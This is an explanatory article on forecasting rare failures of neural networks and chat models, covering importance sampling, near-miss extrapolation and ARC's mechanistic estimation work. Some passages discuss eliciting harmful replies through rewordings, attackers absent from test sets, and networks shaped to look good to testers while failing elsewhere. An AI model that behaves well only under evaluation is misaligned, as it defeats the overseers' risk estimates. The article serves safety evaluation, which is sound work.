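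To estimate how often a rare failure will occur, a forecaster can trigger it on purpose and correct for having done so, extrapolate from near misses, or try to calculate the rate from the network's weights. Researchers have used the first two methods on chat models, but the third works only on much simpler networks.

### Triggering failures and reweighting them

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that causes many failures, in place of the ordinary distribution $p$. Each failure then gets a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, which is small if the input $x$ is much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If $F(x)$ is 1 when the network fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise, the failure rate in ordinary use is

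$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

For example, suppose the chat model leaks an address only if a message contains both a certain misspelling and a certain product code. Each occurs in one message in 10,000, independently of the other, so the true rate is one in 100 million. The company writes 1,000 test messages and tosses a coin for each element to decide whether to include it. About 250 messages contain both, and all of them cause a leak. The combination has a probability of 1/4 in the test and 1/100,000,000 in ordinary use, so each leak has a weight of $4 \times 10^{-8}$. The estimate is

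$$\frac{250 \times 4 \times 10^{-8}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-8}$$

This is the true rate, and chance will usually move the estimate by no more than about 11 per cent. A thousand ordinary messages would almost certainly have shown no leaks.

The example works well because the company already knows the trigger. Suppose an unusual mixture of two languages also causes leaks, in one in a million messages. If the test messages contain this mixture no more often than real ones do, 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will still be about one in 100 million, although the true rate is 100 times higher. With enough repetitions, the average estimate would approach the true rate, but nearly every individual estimate would be far too low.

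The company also has to know how likely each test message is in ordinary use, and nobody knows this for real customers' messages. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), avoided the problem by inventing eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters and random Spanish words, and drawing every token independently. They counted it as a failure when a small transformer, with one, two or four layers, gave a particular token the highest logit.

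To measure the true rates, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution. They then chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion token would come up only about four times in that many runs, so the measured rates are rough at that end. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of 65,536 runs, which is too few for random sampling to be of much use.

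Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding triggers. One raises the probability of each token according to how much it tends to increase the target's logit, and treats each position separately. The other is a random walk that changes one token at a time and favours inputs with a high target logit, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both outperformed random sampling and two methods that extrapolate from activations. The random walk was the better of the two on larger models, which Wu and Hilton think respond more to combinations of tokens.

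A later study makes these searches look less dependable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions and found that the searches often fail to find any trigger for the rarest tokens, in which case the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a forecaster wouldn't know.

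One of the older activation methods can give a nonzero estimate even when none of the sampled inputs produces the target token. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, and combines every part with every remainder. From 65,536 inputs this would give about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true of real activations. Parulekar and Liu found that its estimates are too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

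Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. Suppose one activation in ten brings the target token's logit within some distance of the highest logit, one in ten of those brings it closer still, and so on. After nine steps, the combined probability is one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations that passed, copies them and moves the copies slightly at random, so there are always enough left to count.

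The estimates from splitting were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombining did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears a missed failure more than a false alarm might reasonably choose recombining despite its greater bias.

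### Rare replies to a single question

Those experiments covered single tokens from tiny models. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from chat models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful reply to a fixed question.

They drew replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They could calculate these weights exactly because both models assign a probability to every token. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

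In the brute-force runs, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When it instead chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the requests in 10,000 tries at each.

The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful. Its estimates are also hard to check for very rare behaviours, where it would be most useful. One published estimate is about five in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to test it.

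A low rate for one wording of a request is also poor evidence about other wordings. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability varies across everything people might type.

### Extrapolating from near misses

An input can come close to causing a failure without causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures among many more inputs than they test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

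$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

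$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the company tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has a leak probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. A straight line on this scale means it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of messages.

| Number of messages | Leak probability that one message is expected to reach | Source |
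|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | extrapolated |

Even if the company saw no leaks in its tests, it should expect a million messages to include one with about a 6.5 per cent chance of causing a leak.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, mostly with machine-written requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. Their other settings for this test included forecasts from as few as 100 queries. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

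Most of these tests defined the behaviour as one exact sentence, because its probability can be calculated in a single pass through the model, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies and searched them for a keyword, and the forecasts were still accurate. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they always drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source.

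Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In the original experiments, only 34 per cent of forecasts had been too low.

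Their error analysis suggests how both results can be right. The usual way of fitting the line makes forecasts slightly too high on average, even when the scores follow a straight line. But forecasts can be far too low if a dangerous kind of input is missing from the test set. Suppose one message in 50,000 comes from someone skilled at tricking chatbots. A test set of 1,000 messages will probably contain none, so the line describes only ordinary customers. Jones and colleagues had generated all the queries about a given substance from one instruction to a language model, which probably made the queries more alike than real prompts are.

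Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. They tested this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. An early version without safeguards also improved the forecasts, but it raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A model can become more predictable by failing more reliably, so developers would have to check its risk separately.

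Importance sampling and extrapolation can also be combined. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 per cent of a set of reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70 per cent, with good results. This was a mild test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

### Estimating a rate from structure

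Some failures are so hard to trigger that no search will find them, but a forecaster could still estimate their probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but if we treat the output as random, the probability that a random input produces it is about 1 in $2^{256}$.

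ARC wants to make estimates of this kind for neural networks. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, the example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find an input that meets all three conditions. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million runs in total, and analysing what causes each one might reduce that further.

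The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same one-in-a-million inputs met all three, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An analyst therefore has to find any mechanism in the network that makes the conditions occur together.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read such an analysis, which could be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take it as input and produce the estimate, so the analysis only has to be correct and in a form the algorithm can use. Other researchers, such as Gao, want people to understand how networks work.

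### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges such estimates against random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that for every network design, some estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator receives the network's weights and a suitable explanation of their structure, and must deduce the average output from these without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical.

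Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a part of the input that stays fixed and $x$ is a part that varies at random. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$, the context $c$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The principle requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right]$$

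The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. With a tolerance of 0.01, that means 10,000 runs, and the estimator may take only about as long as those runs would. The explanation may be at most roughly as long as the list of weights.

The context $c$ rules out a trivial solution, in which the explanation just contains the network's average output and the estimator returns that number. Each context has its own average, and there are usually far too many for a short explanation to list.

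ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it works by deduction in this way, but has no formal definition of the word. Its example is a network that takes $n$-bit inputs and whose average output should be 0 according to a rough analysis. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because the results cover only those 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. This guards against a network that behaves well on every input anyone tries and badly elsewhere, though the estimate may seem perverse.

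The argument for the principle is that large departures from a simple estimate don't happen by accident. Suppose a rough analysis gives an average of 0.5 and the true average is 0.49. If that difference is larger than chance allows, something in the network causes it, and an explanation could describe the cause. ARC also expects an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

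That is an intuition, not a proof. One surprising consequence of the conjecture would be that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The basic version is only that a suitable explanation exists. ARC has a stronger version in which finding the explanation takes no more computation, up to a constant factor, than training the network did.

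### Passing a distribution through a random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) shows that, for one type of network, estimates made without running the network can be more efficient than sampling. The networks are multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, as they are before training starts, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The goal is to estimate the average output of one particular network over those inputs.

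Instead of passing individual inputs through the network, their method passes a description of all the inputs at once. A tiny example shows the steps. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first layer compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2)$$

The sums inside the brackets also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. ReLU replaces the negative half of each bell curve with zeros, which gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ each a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If the next layer computes $2h_1 - h_2$, the output has mean 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 = 1.70, with no approximation so far.

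If another ReLU follows, its average output depends on the whole shape of the distribution of $2h_1 - h_2$, which is no longer a bell curve. Approximating that distribution by a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives an average of 0.744, which is 15 per cent higher than the true value of 0.646.

Wu and colleagues reduce this error by tracking more numbers, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. At each layer, the method calculates new cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights, and it uses the final mean as its estimate. Wide layers help because a sum of hundreds of small contributions is close to a bell curve. For a network of width $n$, if the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$, the squared error shrinks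 in proportion to $1/n^K$.

For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. For probabilities around one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30 per cent, while sampling with that many runs would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

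These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current programs often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has tuned them for the hardware. A more basic problem is that the advantage shrinks with depth, from around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers to 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again at greater widths.

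In 2026, ARC set a public contest that used deeper networks, with 32 layers. One entrant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that formulas alone did not work well enough, and that running the network on carefully chosen random inputs "remains the actual frontier" for the first phase. One entrant's account doesn't rule out a better formula, but it fits ARC's earlier finding that formulas do worse on deeper networks.

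### Why training breaks the method

The method relies on high-order cumulants being small, which is usually true when the weights are random, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1 at random, and a trained neuron computes their product, $z = xy$. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent. It would estimate a 1/8 chance that all three equal 1, but the true chance is 1/4.

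Tracking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four. ARC proposes supplying the estimator with "advice" about which combinations matter and updating it after every training step, but has not yet found a way to do so.

In the May 2026 experiments, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

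### AlgZoo: three small trained networks

ARC released a collection of very small trained networks to see how well people can explain them. *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few internal values after each. ARC counts a network as explained only if the explanation leads to a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

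The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. It keeps two values, $A$ and $B$. After the first number, $x_0$, they are

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_0) \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(-x_0)$$

One of them is always zero, and $A - B$ equals $x_0$. After the second number, $x_1$, the new values are

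$$A' = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - A + B) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$$

$$B' = \text{ReLU}(A - B - x_1) = \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

The network scores the first position $A' - B'$ and the second $B' - A'$, and picks the position with the higher score.

| Numbers | $A$, $B$ | $A'$, $B'$ | Scores | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | first |
| −1, −4 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | −3, 3 | second |

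The trained network works the same way, but its weights are less tidy. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, knowing which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the network's accuracy depends on how close $a_0$ and $a_1$ are to being equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048.

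The network therefore makes mistakes only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal. On a graph of the two inputs, these mistakes fill two thin wedges beside the line $x_0 = x_1$. Together, the wedges span an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians. All directions are equally likely for the inputs ARC used, so the error rate is about

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

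This is very close to the measured rate. It took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

To check that an explanation isn't just a long list of coincidences, ARC also counts how surprising each fact in it is, in bits. The signs and rough sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, the comparisons in the four regions 4, and the two near-equalities about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much information as training had to put into the network to make it accurate, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

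The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region would take too much work, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

This approach has not worked on the third network, which has 432 parameters and reads ten numbers, although ARC did find features in it. One of its 16 neurons approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. Another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with the largest of a slightly different selection of the numbers. These values are useful for the task because the second-largest number is the largest one left when the maximum is removed. ARC used this idea to build a network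 by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

But none of this has given an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, which is 95.3 per cent. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. The descriptions of the first five are only approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about half a percentage point. ARC has posed the network as an open challenge, and it would regard matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection as a major breakthrough.

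### Hidden structure and real inputs

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by a researcher at ARC, states that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and turning it into advice. The researcher thinks that good solutions for simple models would be a big step forward and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be no better than running it. ARC's answer is to watch training and record structure as it forms. That might work for a developer, but not for an outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights.

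Finally, the estimators need a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for random numbers from a bell curve but not for customers' messages. The ARC researcher suggests learning the distribution of inputs from samples and using deduction only for the network. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. This argument is less convincing for messages from people trying to trick the model. ARC has spent very little time on this problem. Until someone solves it, the company couldn't estimate its chat model's leak rate from the weights, even with a perfect explanation of them.
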